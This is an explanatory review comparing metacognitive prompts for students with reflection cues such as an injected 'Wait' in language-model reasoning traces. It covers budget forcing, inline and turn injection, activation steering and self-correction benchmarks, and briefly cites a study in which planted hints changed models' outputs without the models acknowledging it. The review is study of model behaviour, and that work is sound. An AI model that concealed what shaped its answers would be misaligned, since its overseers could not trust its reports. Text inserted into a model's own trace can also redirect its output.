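# What research on metacognitive prompts predicts about reflection cues injected into language models

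## What reflection prompts are, for learners and for language models

A metacognitive prompt is a short question or hint that asks learners to plan, check or revise their own thinking, without giving them any of the subject matter. Teachers have used such prompts for decades, and educational psychologists have tested them in controlled trials for more than twenty years. Engineers now do something that looks similar with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They put a word like "Wait", or a sentence like "Check that step", into the text the model is working from. A reflection cue is text that someone adds from outside to make a model check or revise its reasoning or conduct. Research on these cues is only a few years old, so it would be very useful if engineers could predict their effects from the older research.

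### Prompts for learners

Metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Suppose four friends split a restaurant bill and one of them works out that each owes £9. Nobody ordered a main course under £15, so she notices that the figure looks wrong, which is monitoring. She then adds the bill up again, which is control. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, describes the two as a loop in which people's assessment of their own competence at a task guides what they do next. Either half can fail alone. She might feel uneasy and pay the £9 anyway, or she might re-add a bill she had right the first time.

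Students often know how to monitor and control their learning but don't do it. In *Expertise reversal effects in writing-to-learn*, Nückles, Hübner and colleagues (2009) studied psychology undergraduates who kept a journal about a weekly seminar. One prompt, "Which main points haven't I understood yet?", asked for monitoring. Another, "What possibilities do I now have to overcome my comprehension problem?", asked for control. Neither question mentions psychology. The researchers' example of monitoring is "I have not yet understood the exact difference between Piaget and Carey" (two theorists of how children's thinking develops). Their example of a planned remedy is a student deciding to recall the presentation that explained the different approaches.

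Nückles and colleagues call such prompts "strategy activators", a term from the instructional theorists Reigeluth and Stein. The prompt calls up a strategy that the learner can already carry out but uses too little, or not at all, without being asked. Psychologists call this a production deficiency, and it has at least two causes: a student may not know that the strategy would help with the task, or may have had little practice applying it there. If a student lacks the skill altogether, the prompt has nothing to activate.

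Hübner, Nückles and Renkl (2006), in *Prompting Cognitive and Metacognitive Processing in Writing-to-Learn Enhances Learning Outcomes*, place the prompts in a cycle. A student organises the material and connects it with what she knows, monitors her understanding, plans a remedy for any gap, and returns to organising and connecting to carry it out. Prompts for the first step ("What example can you think of...?") are cognitive, and only those for monitoring and planning a remedy are metacognitive. The cycle can fail at any step, which matters when judging a prompt. A good prompt may help a student find a gap, but she can't close it if she has no text to reread.

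### How a model writes, and why one word can redirect it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the whole text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. That token joins the text, and the next step starts from the longer version. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, give the rule in a form that comes down to this:

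next token ~ p( · | question, all tokens written so far)

A language model computes the probabilities for the next token in the same way regardless of who wrote the earlier tokens. If an engineer stops the program, adds a word to the end of the unfinished text and restarts it, the model computes the same probabilities as if it had generated that word itself.

Many current models write out their working before they answer. This reasoning trace ends with a special end-of-thinking marker. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Asked for the angle whose sine is −1/2, the model works out which range of angles is allowed, writes "Wait, let me double-check", tries −π/6, finds that it fits, and only then gives it as the answer. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" are called reflection tokens because the model usually re-examines its work after them.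 The trace also influences the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), experimenters planted hints in the traces of three models, and an item that had appeared in over 99% of the models' answers disappeared from most of them.

So an inserted word becomes part of the evidence for the next one. How much it changes depends on what the model has learned to expect after it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, split the probability of a response into two factors:

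p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) × p(y | x, c)

Here x is the question, c the opening words and y everything after them. When a model writes the whole response itself, both factors affect the result. When an engineer supplies the opening, a technique called prefilling, the first factor drops out, and the cue can affect the rest of the response only through the second.

To test that second factor, they trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers have published its training data, from the same intermediate point. One copy learned from the original data, in which "Okay" opens 83% of the artificially generated reasoning traces. The other learned from the same data with "chicken" in place of "okay". When supplied with "Chicken", the copy trained on the original data tended to continue with "Little" or "McN", and on one factorisation problem it invented a puzzle about chicken nuggets. The other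 copy continued with a comma and then "let" or "so", the way a worked solution begins, and it solved the problem. Whether a word leads a model to reason therefore depends on the contexts in which it appeared in the training data, not on the word itself.

"Wait" very probably got its effect in the same way. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched for the word in Olmo-3's output at successive stages of training. It appeared about 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage and about four times after the next, whose data included reasoning traces. Of 18 models that lacked the word before reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, only one acquired it. These results identify the stage of training at which the word appeared, not the particular documents it came from, but they fit the chicken experiment well. Models learned "wait" along with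 many examples of what people, or other models, write after it.

Models also write "Wait" without being prompted. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, measured how likely one 32-billion-parameter model was to open a new paragraph of its trace with "Wait". The average was about 15% in traces that ended in a right answer and 26% in traces that ended in a wrong one. Typical continuations were "Wait, but actually" and "Wait, but in this case". An engineer who inserts the word raises that probability to 100% at a chosen point. When the model writes "Wait" unaided, something in the preceding text made the word likely, and the figures suggest that it was often a problem in the reasoning. An inserted "Wait" doesn't depend on the preceding text, so it supplies the usual sign that monitoring has found an error whether or not there is one.

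### The forms a cue can take

A simple arithmetic problem shows how the forms differ. A shop takes 25% off an $80 jacket and then adds 10% tax. The customer pays $66, because the reduced price is $60 and the tax on it is $6. Suppose a model instead combines the two percentages and writes in its trace, "25% off and 10% on makes 15% off. 15% of 80 is 12, so the price is 68."

At this point the model generates its end-of-thinking marker. In budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*, the software suppresses the marker and appends "Wait". The trace now ends "so the price is 68. Wait", and the model has to continue from there, ideally with something like "the tax applies to the reduced price". In the paper's own example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the appended "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and reached 3. The paper also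 uses the name "budget forcing" for the reverse operation, in which the software inserts the marker early to cut the reasoning short, but only the lengthening version is a reflection cue. Researchers still use the technique. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), they discard a finished answer, delete the marker before it, append "Wait" and let a Qwen3.5 model continue the same trace.

The word can also be inserted earlier. An engineer might delete everything in the jacket trace after "makes 15% off", type "Hmm" before the model has used the wrong percentage, and let it continue. This is inline injection, in which the cue sits inside the model's own unfinished text as if the model had written it. Budget forcing is the case where the cue comes at the very end. The cue can be longer than a word. Jeon and colleagues tried whole instructions such as "Solve with a different way", as well as "turtle"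 and "banana", to test whether the meaning of the inserted text mattered. *AlphaOne* (2025), which treats "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" as switches from fast to slow thinking, follows a schedule fixed in advance, so nobody has to find the faulty step first.

A gentler method adds no text and only changes how likely the model is to write a reflection token. Before a model draws a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the scores determine the probabilities. Fan and colleagues add a number to the scores of the reflection tokens. Under ordinary sampling, adding d to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by e^d. If "Wait" had a 20% probability after the bad step in the jacket trace, a bonus of 1 would raise it to about 40%, and a penalty of 1 would cut it to about 8%. The number moves steadily back and forth between a maximum bonus and an equal penalty as the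 text grows, making reflection more likely in some stretches and less likely in others. Engineers use this method for the same purpose as a cue, though it isn't strictly one, since nothing enters the text from outside and the model may still not write the word.

Unlike these methods, which let the model continue its own message, turn injection ends that message. Chat software wraps every message in special markers that show whether it came from the user or the model. The engineer closes the model's message after "68", adds a new user message, perhaps "Check your last step", and opens a new message for the model. If the cut falls in the middle of a reasoning trace, Jeon and colleagues first add the end-of-thinking marker so that the interrupted message is properly formed. Their standard cue was "Resolve this concisely." An engineer could deliver the same words inline, and only the markers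 around them would differ. Those markers are also tokens, so they shift the probabilities of what follows, as any other text does.

The last form is a standing instruction, such as "Check each step before you answer", given before the problem arrives. It can go in the system prompt, which is text that whoever runs the chatbot puts ahead of the conversation. An instruction to apply the discount before the tax would not be the counterpart of a metacognitive prompt, because it supplies some of the subject matter. Muennighoff and colleagues tested a similar instruction, a general request to think for a short or a long time, as an alternative to budget forcing. A standing instruction can't respond to anything that happens later. It is there whether or not the model nets the percentages, and in a long trace it may come thousands of tokens before the mistake.

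### What the research on learners would have to predict

"Which main points haven't I understood yet?" and "Wait" both add no subject matter and assume that the learner or model already has the necessary skill. Jeon and colleagues make the second assumption explicit when they suggest that correcting a model may mean redirecting it toward a solution it can already reach. This is the same idea as the strategy activator.

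Unlike "Wait", the student's question specifies what to look for, and a companion question asks what she will do about it. The student also knows that the question came from a teacher and can choose to ignore it. With an inline cue, nothing in the model's input marks the word as someone else's.

It is also unclear whether language models have any metacognition to prompt. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that they have none, because developers did not design them to monitor their output as they generate it or to correct for bad sources. Liu and colleagues treat the question as open, and note that papers on AI often use "metacognition" for any reflection followed by revision, which only loosely fits the term's meaning in psychology.

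The comparison does not require an answer to that question. If the traces that models learned from contain real checks followed by real corrections, a cue may trigger behaviour that responds to the same conditions as a student's, whatever happens inside the model. But models may have learned mainly the wording. A cue would then reliably produce sentences that look like checking, and the findings about learners would be a poor guide to whether the cue improves the answer.

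Results from the two fields are hard to compare because they use different measures. Trials with learners often report an effect size called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. If g is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, the average student who got prompts did better than about 69% of the students who got none. Tests on models usually report the percentage of problems solved, and there is no simple conversion from one to the other. The trials therefore can't be used to estimate how many points "Wait" will add on a mathematics test, but they can be used to predict the direction of an effect and the conditions under which it should grow, vanish or reverse. The question is whether the things that make a prompt work or fail with a student also make a cue work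 or fail with a model.

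## What trials with learners found, and the predictions they yield

In trials with learners, metacognitive prompts have a moderate benefit on average, but the results vary a lot between trials. The averages come from meta-analyses, which pool trials and give more weight to the more precise ones. For learning on computers, Guo (2021), in *Using Metacognitive Prompts to Promote Self-Regulated Learning and Academic Performance*, found an average effect of g = 0.45 on performance (95% interval 0.24 to 0.65) and 0.38 on self-regulation (0.25 to 0.50). Self-regulation means how far students plan, monitor and adjust their own learning. Each interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

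*Let Learners Monitor the Learning Content and Their Learning Behavior!* (Dignath, van Ewijk and colleagues, 2023) pooled 32 interventions, with 3,492 participants, in which students used tools such as learning journals and self-assessment checklists over several weeks. The average effect on achievement tests was d = 0.42 (d is almost the same measure as g), with a wide interval from 0.14 to 0.70. The effect on self-regulation was only 0.19. The smaller effect on self-regulation is a little awkward for the theory that prompts improve test scores by improving self-regulation. But the trials measured self-regulation with questionnaires, which are a crude measure, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

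A related kind of prompt asks learners to explain the material to themselves as they study. It is only partly metacognitive, since learners have to work directly on the subject matter. Its average effect is larger, at g = 0.55 (interval 0.45 to 0.65) across 69 comparisons with 5,917 people, but some of that may come from extra study time. The effect was 0.72 where prompted learners took longer than the others and 0.41 where both groups took about the same time, although this difference too could be chance. A cue gives a model extra text to work in, so some of any benefit from the cue may likewise come from the extra text.

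### How far to trust the averages

About 70% of the variation among the effects that Dignath and colleagues pooled reflects real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. For self-explanation, the figure is about 65%. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor of how well a particular prompt will work, and the conditions under which a prompt works matter more.

The averages may also be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a trial that found something. Small trials are the most likely to go unpublished, so a common check is whether the small trials in a collection report larger effects than the big ones. Dignath and colleagues found a lopsided pattern, which they attribute to differences between the studies rather than publication bias. However, they write that larger studies had effects closer to zero, as publication bias would produce,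 while their statistical test indicates the opposite, so the check is inconclusive. Hitt (2023), in a meta-analysis of school mathematics, found smaller effects in dissertations than in journal articles, which is consistent with some inflation.

It would take 274 unpublished trials with no effect to pull the average for self-explanation from 0.55 to below 0.1. The benefit is therefore probably real, but this doesn't show that 0.55 is the right size. It seems safest to trust the direction of these averages and treat their size as an upper estimate.

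### Noticing a gap without the means to close it

One pair of experiments helps explain why the results vary. In *Do learning protocols support learning strategies and outcomes?*, Berthold, Nückles and Renkl (2007) had 84 psychology undergraduates watch a videotaped lecture and write a learning protocol, an account of what they had learned and understood. One group got six cognitive prompts, which asked them to organise the material and connect it with what they already knew. Another got six metacognitive prompts, a mixed group got three of each, and a control group got none.

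Students given metacognitive prompts wrote more about their own understanding, as instructed, but learned no more than the control group. Students given cognitive or mixed prompts learned more, and the statistical analysis attributed their gain to the organising and connecting they had done.

Hübner and colleagues suspected that monitoring by itself had not helped because of the experiment's set-up. The students could not watch the lecture again and had no text of it, so anyone who noticed a gap could not close it. Berthold's team had first presented the experiment in 2004, and Hübner and colleagues published a follow-up in 2006, with a full journal version in 2009. They used nearly the same procedure with 103 students, but after half an hour of writing, every student received a text of the lecture and another half hour to revise. They also split the mixed condition in two. One mixed group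 got monitoring questions only, while the other was also asked how to overcome the problems it found. Two raters scored comprehension from 1 to 6.

| Prompts | Score at once | Score after 7 days | Monitoring comments | Remedies planned | Repairs in revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.18 | 2.94 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Cognitive | 3.84 | 3.62 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Metacognitive | 3.96 | 3.61 | 14.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
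| Mixed, no planning question | 3.93 | 3.60 | 5.8 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Mixed, with planning question | 4.41 | 4.18 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 |

The last three columns are averages per student. This time metacognitive prompts alone beat no prompts by about 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. In the mixed group that got only monitoring questions, students wrote nearly six comments about their understanding but planned almost no remedies in their first draft. Once they had the text, they made about three repairs each, while students in the other mixed group, who had also been asked how to overcome their problems, made nearly eight. Students who noticed a problem rarely planned how to fix it unless a question asked them to.

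The amount of monitoring is a poor guide to the benefit. The students who scored highest wrote less than a third as many monitoring comments as those given metacognitive prompts alone. How often a model writes "wait" after a cue may therefore be a poor measure of how much the cue helped.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. Each group in the follow-up had only 20 to 22 students. Neither experiment gave the text to only some of its students, so the claim that the text made the difference depends on comparing two experiments with different participants.

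### A trial that found no effect

*Exploring the effects of metacognitive prompts on learning outcomes* (Juhaňák, Juřík and colleagues, 2025, Australasian Journal of Educational Technology) reports a null result. In the study, 110 Czech students of the humanities and social sciences read eight pages about optics, a subject they were unlikely to know. Half the students saw prompts before the first page, halfway through and after the last page. The others saw general instructions for the same length of time. On a test of 24 questions, the prompted students got 16.5 right on average and the others 16.2. The odds of a correct answer were 1.12 times as high with prompts, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.50, so the data are consistent with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

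The difference in scores is about a tenth of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size only just fails to rule out an effect as large as Guo's average, so the result counts against the prompts but doesn't overturn the average. The set-up may also have limited the prompts' effect. The software moved on after five minutes even if the student hadn't finished the page, which happened in a considerable number of cases. The last prompt came after the last page, apparently too late for anyone to reread anything. Hübner and colleagues suspected much the same obstacle in the earlier experiment.

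### Five predictions

Prediction 1 is that a cue works only where the skill exists but goes unused. In the follow-up experiment, students without prompts averaged less than one monitoring comment and planned no remedies. Students with metacognitive prompts did plenty of both. The prompts didn't teach them how, so they evidently already knew.

There is weaker evidence that prompts help only learners who already have the skill. Researchers seldom check for the skill beforehand, so when a prompt fails, there may be another explanation. Young children seem to be an exception, since they benefit from interventions while their ability to monitor themselves is still developing. *Are metacognition interventions in young children effective?* (Eberhart, Schäfer and Bryce, 2025) pooled 67 studies of children in preschool and elementary school and found an average effect of 0.48 (interval 0.35 to 0.61).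 But these programmes were meant to build metacognition, so they don't show that a prompt alone is enough. For a model, the prediction is that a cue will help with problems the model can sometimes solve, but not with problems it can't solve at all.

The second prediction is that the wording of a cue matters. The best evidence comes from Hübner and colleagues, who added the question about remedies to a mixed set of prompts and raised the average score from 3.93 to 4.41. That difference could have been due to chance at the first test, but it was clear a week later. Dignath and colleagues found that tools covering both the subject matter and the student's way of studying had effects about 0.40 larger than tools covering only the way of studying. That comparison is across studies, which may also have differed in other ways.

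The same table also contains contrary evidence. The groups given cognitive prompts, metacognitive prompts and mixed prompts without the planning question scored within 0.12 points of each other, although the prompts asked for quite different things. Self-explanation prompts that named a specific piece of content did not work detectably better or worse than general ones. *Designing for Self-Regulation*, a 2026 review of 19 studies, found that prompts to reflect are the most common and that prompts to predict remain little explored. I therefore expect wording to matter for models mainly when it adds a step, such as asking for a repair as well as a check, and less when it only rephrases the request.

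The third prediction is that a cue helps struggling performers more than skilled ones. It draws on what psychologists call expertise reversal, in which support that helps beginners can become useless, or even harmful, once people are skilled. A student who already checks her work gains little from a reminder to do so, and the reminder may interrupt her.

The evidence from these trials is mixed. Dignath and colleagues found that age made no difference to the effect on achievement, but age is a crude proxy for skill. Contrary to the prediction, Juhaňák and colleagues report that prompts seemed to help high achievers and harm low achievers when the pages were illustrated. But they noticed this after the fact, and they formed the two groups from scores on the final test. The prompted students' scores were more spread out, so this split would almost automatically make their high achievers look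 better, and their low achievers worse, than those in the control group. The wider spread may still mean that prompts helped some students and hurt others, but we can't tell from it which ones.

Predictions 1 and 3 are also in tension, since the weakest learners are the most likely to lack the skill altogether. Together, they imply that a cue should help most at intermediate levels of ability.

With models there is a further complication, which is purely arithmetical. Call the share of wrong answers that a cue turns right the correction rate, and the share of right answers that it turns wrong the corruption rate. If a model's accuracy before the cue is a, then

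change in accuracy = (1 − a) × correction rate − a × corruption rate

Suppose two models both have a correction rate of 20% and a corruption rate of 5%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points. One that starts at 90% loses 2.5, because it has few errors to fix and many right answers to corrupt. A test of prediction 3 therefore has to compare the two rates, not just the final scores.

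The fourth prediction is that many recipients will comply only superficially. Juhaňák and colleagues cite a study in which students answered prompts by copying and pasting text. In a dissertation study, Pape gave prompts to 38 sixth-graders over three weeks and compared them with 34 who got none. The prompted pupils reported more self-regulation but did not perform significantly better. This would happen if some of them had only learned what to report. In *Do self-created metacognitive prompts promote short- and long-term effects*, prompts had no clear overall effect, but how students used them was related to their later performance.

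Other results suggest that empty answers are a limited problem. Students who got the planning question made more than six times as many repairs in their revisions as students without prompts, so much of their compliance was real. Trials of self-explanation in which researchers checked that learners had actually explained something did not have detectably larger effects than trials without such checks. If empty answers were the main problem, those checks would be expected to matter more. For models, the prediction is that a cue will often produce sentences that look like checking without changing the answer or the reasoning behind it.

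Prediction 5 is that an unchanged cue loses its effect over time. The trials that Dignath and colleagues pooled lasted from 2 to 28 weeks, and the effect on achievement was about 0.06 smaller for each additional week. In the seminar study by Nückles and colleagues, the students who received prompts had lost their early lead by the end of the term.

However, Hitt found no difference by the amount of intervention. When Dignath and colleagues examined their most successful studies individually, they found strong effects on achievement in short, medium and very long interventions. Long trials may also differ from short ones in ways unrelated to repetition. Prediction 5 is therefore rather doubtful as a general rule. A model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier weeks, so for such a model the prediction concerns repeats within a single text, such as a third "Wait" after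 two others.

### Two ways in which the comparison breaks down

Researchers usually test learners later, without the prompts, on what they have learned. With a model, they score the same answer that it was cued to check. The cue doesn't change the model's parameters, so nothing carries over to the next problem unless the text stays in the context. Some of the evidence behind the predictions therefore concerns a benefit that models can't get from a cue. For example, the advantage of the planning question became clear only after a week, in what students still knew.

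Unnecessary checking also affects students and models differently. A student who rereads a passage she already understood loses a few minutes, but a model that has correctly worked out $66 for the jacket may change its answer to $68 when it checks again, which lowers its score. Trials with learners provide very little evidence about this risk. The closest evidence comes from the revised protocol, where Hübner and colleagues counted the repairs students made but not the correct statements they spoiled. The corruption rate therefore has to come from tests on models.

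The other difference is that learners know the prompt comes from someone else, and they form an opinion of it. In Berthold's experiment, the students who received effective prompts did not find the strategies more helpful than the control group did. Berthold and colleagues concluded that teachers should also persuade students of the strategies' value. Who delivers the support may matter too. Eberhart and colleagues found that programmes run by teachers or built into the task materials did better than programmes run by researchers, though only on two outcomes related to self-regulated learning.

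An empty check after an inline cue probably occurs because the training data contained many checks that found nothing. It can't have the same cause as a bored student's pasted answer to a teacher, since an inline cue has no visible sender. A cue in a user's message does have a sender, which makes it more like a teacher's prompt but also means the model may take the request to check as a hint that its answer is wrong.

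## Checking that the model has a skill for the cue to trigger

According to prediction 1, a cue helps only if the model can already find and fix its mistake but doesn't do so unprompted. An uncorrected mistake doesn't show whether the model could have found and fixed it, so an engineer needs to learn this some other way before choosing the cue's wording or timing.

### Two reasons why a mistake stays in place

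Psychologists met the same problem when they studied children's memory. A child who has to remember a row of pictures can repeat their names under her breath. In the 1960s John Flavell found that some children who didn't do this on their own could when an adult told them to, and then remembered more. This is called a production deficiency. A child who can't yet use the strategy at all has an availability deficiency. Ann Brown and others extended this work to how children monitor their own learning.

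If a model answers $68 instead of $66 to the jacket problem, the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether it has a production deficiency or an availability deficiency. With a production deficiency, it may correct the answer after a change that carries no information about discounts or taxes, such as an added "Wait". With an availability deficiency, it needs more information or more training. A failed cue doesn't prove that the skill is missing, since a different cue might have worked. A successful cue is better evidence that the model has the skill, provided that the model doesn't also abandon its right answers.

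A model may also have only part of the skill. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with labels computed from the models' own internal activations, the numbers a model calculates while predicting the next token. The models then had to label new sentences. Llama-3.1-8B learned to do this, most easily when the labels tracked something with a clear meaning, but it stayed well below the best achievable score. The researchers conclude that models can monitor only a subset of their activations. Even this is uncertain, because the activations depend on the sentence, so a model might learn the labels from the sentences alone.

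### Mistakes that models correct only in someone else's text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates the two deficiencies by putting the same mistake in two places. In one version, the model continues a message of its own that already contains a wrong answer, such as "The answer is 3" when asked what 1 + 1 is. In the other, the wrong answer is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. If a model corrects the user's 3 but lets its own stand, it evidently knows the right answer, so lack of knowledge can't be the reason it failed to correct itself.

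Tsui tested 14 models that answer without a reasoning trace. The mistakes appeared in 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems where another model had inserted an error, and 448 harder problems with real errors from model-written solutions. The table gives the average share of cases the models answered correctly.

| Where the mistake was | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder problems |
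|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own message | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| Model's own message, then "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| User's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |

Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own mistakes ÷ accuracy on the user's mistakes)

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, recovered from 65.2% of the word-problem mistakes in the user's message but only 1.9% of those in its own, so its blind spot was 97%. The average blind spot over all models and problem sets was 64.5%, and adding "Wait" cut it by 89.3%. The word gives no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have had the skill, as expected in a production deficiency.

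The same figures allow a rough test of the other half of the prediction, that a cue can't supply a missing skill. On the harder problems, 12 of the 14 models did no better after "Wait" than with the user's text. DeepSeek-V3 got 78% right with the user's text and 77% after "Wait", while the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B got 18% and 19%. The score with the user's text isn't a strict ceiling, since Llama-3.3-70B rose from 36% with that text to 46% after "Wait". But in general, models that did poorly when the mistake was in the user's message also did poorly after the cue.

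Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Qwen3-14B allows a comparison with the same parameters, because users can switch its reasoning on and off. Averaged over the three problem sets, it recovered from 12% of its mistakes with reasoning off, 87% with reasoning off and "Wait" added, and 84% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the model already corrected nearly as many mistakes as it did with the cue, so a cue had little left to trigger. Many current models have reasoning on by default.

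Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. The typical answer in ordinary collections of questions and model answers contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction, while the typical answer in two of the collections produced by reasoning models contains between 30 and 170. Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections and reduced its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, yet the model got much better at correcting mathematical mistakes, so it seems to have learned a habit of correcting rather than new mathematics.

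There may be more than one way to trigger the habit. Tsui compared a model's activations when the mistake was its own with those when it was the user's, and took the average difference as a direction. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along this direction, towards the user's version, raised its accuracy on word problems from 2% to 31%. A push of the same size in a random direction raised it only to 3%. Adding "Wait" also led to many corrections, but it hardly moved the activations along Tsui's direction. So the word apparently doesn't work by making the model treat its own text as someone else's. Tsui suggests it draws on associations from early training, where such words often came before rechecking.

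These results overstate what a cue can do in practice, because the models did not make the planted mistakes themselves. Tsui also took mistakes that three models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. These figures are a lower bound on unused skill, since a better cue might have caught more of the mistakes, but they are far below the figures in the table. Models tend to make real mistakes on problems that are hard for them, where a failure to correct the mistake is more likely to come from a missing skill.

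### Signs of the skill before reasoning training

If "Wait" draws on early training, it should work even in models not yet trained to hold a conversation or write a reasoning trace. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI tested 40 versions of the open model OLMo-2, saved at different points in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text from the web and other sources. They gave each version flawed solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, and added "Wait," at the end.

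One question concerned a short program that splits a text into two words and swaps them. A half-trained version of a model had to find an input that would produce a given output, but it put the words in the wrong order. After the cue "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and reversed them. Across 240 combinations of six problem sets and 40 model versions, the model corrected at least one planted mistake in 231 and at least one of its own in 154. Because one correction was enough to count, these results show that the skill exists early, but not that it is reliable. Performance on planted mistakes rose steadily with the amount of pretraining, while the rise on the models' own mistakes was much weaker in most subjects.

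The researchers also varied the ending on one set of word problems. Some flawed solutions had no cue, some ended in "Wait," and some in "Wait, I made a mistake". The accuracy with "Wait," fitted a simple mixture:

accuracy with "Wait," = e × accuracy when told of a mistake + (1 − e) × accuracy with no cue

Here e is the share of responses in which the model openly acknowledged an error, and the last term counts only answers that it corrected without comment. If a model acknowledges an error in 40% of responses, and solves 60% of problems when told of a mistake and 10% with no cue, the formula gives 30%. The cue helped by making the model more likely to acknowledge an error. When the model didn't acknowledge one, it did about as well with "Wait," as with no cue.

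On one of the programming tasks, the models began to flag their own errors earlier in training than they could fix them. As with the students who wrote learning protocols, noticing an error didn't guarantee fixing it.

*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, with a version that other developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. The pretrained model re-examined its work in about 0.6% of its answers to a set of 500 competition problems. When the researchers gave it the fine-tuned model's reasoning, cut off just before that model had written "wait", it re-examined the work in 18.6% of cases. The fine-tuned model did so almost every time. The pretrained model therefore had the behaviour but needed the right context, and even then often didn't produce it.

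They also amplified reflection directly. They averaged the model's activations just before it wrote "wait", subtracted the average at similar points where no reflection followed, and used the difference as a direction v. While the model worked, they changed its activations h according to

new h = h + α × v × (h · v)

where h · v measures how far the activations already point in that direction and α sets the strength. In Llama 3.1 8B this raised accuracy on the 500 problems from 44.0% to 57.7%. In Qwen2.5 7B accuracy rose from 44.8% to 56.8%. Part of the gain might come simply from longer answers, because Llama's grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,900. But adding "wait" at the end of its answers made them longer still, at nearly 3,800 tokens, and lowered accuracy to 40.1%.

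That last result seems to contradict Tsui's, where "Wait" greatly helped a model from the same family correct planted mistakes in easier problems. The results probably differ because every text in Tsui's test contained a mistake, whereas 44% of the answers in the test by Zhu and colleagues were already right, so the cue could lead the model to change right answers to wrong ones.

Amplifying reflection improved scores less in models fine-tuned on reasoning traces. One with 7 billion parameters rose from 92.7% to 93.5%. The small gain fits the idea that a model already using the skill has little left to gain, but a model that starts at 92.7% also has few mistakes to fix.

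### When models could not judge their own answers

Evidence from 2023 suggested that models lacked the skill a reflection cue is meant to trigger. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. They called this intrinsic self-correction because the model got no outside information about whether it was right. Earlier studies had reported large improvements from similar methods.

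Accuracy fell for every model on nearly every test. After two rounds of review, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on school word problems, and Llama-2 dropped from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on these problems, but it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge after a single round. The researchers tried rewording the review request on two models, but this didn't reverse the decline.

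Huang and colleagues found that the earlier improvements depended on the answer key. In those studies, the software checked each answer against the key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the word problems, which means it fixed about a third of its wrong answers. Some fixes may have been lucky second attempts, especially on the multiple-choice questions, where ruling out one option narrows the choice. Still, GPT-3.5 could fix a fair number of its mistakes. Without the key, it didn't identify which answers needed fixing, and when it changed an answer to a word problem, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one.

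In the terms used for learners, control was partly available but monitoring was not. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) summarises another study in which models similarly could not reliably find mistakes "even in the most simple and unambiguous cases". A request to check is a poor cue for such a model because it can't do the checking.

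Later work has narrowed this conclusion in two ways, and the 2023 title no longer holds for language models in general. First, Tsui's comparison suggests that models sometimes failed to correct themselves even though they had the knowledge to do so, because the same models did much better when the mistake was the user's. Second, training on traces that contain corrections greatly improves self-correction. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2% of planted mistakes in its own word-problem solutions, while a model built on the same base and trained on 600,000 reasoning examples recovered from 60%.

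But Tsui didn't repeat the 2023 experiment. A model could recover from planted mistakes by distrusting every answer and starting each problem again, even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that models failed to make this distinction, and only a test that includes right answers can show whether a newer model can make it.

### What training ties to the word "wait"

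Training can give a model the habit of correcting itself, so it matters what each model learned and which words it learned to use. Kou and colleagues counted "wait" in the output of 120 models and traced where it came from. They were particularly interested in reinforcement learning applied to a pretrained model without first training it on worked examples. Developers had reported that "wait" became more frequent during such training, and some took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect without being taught.

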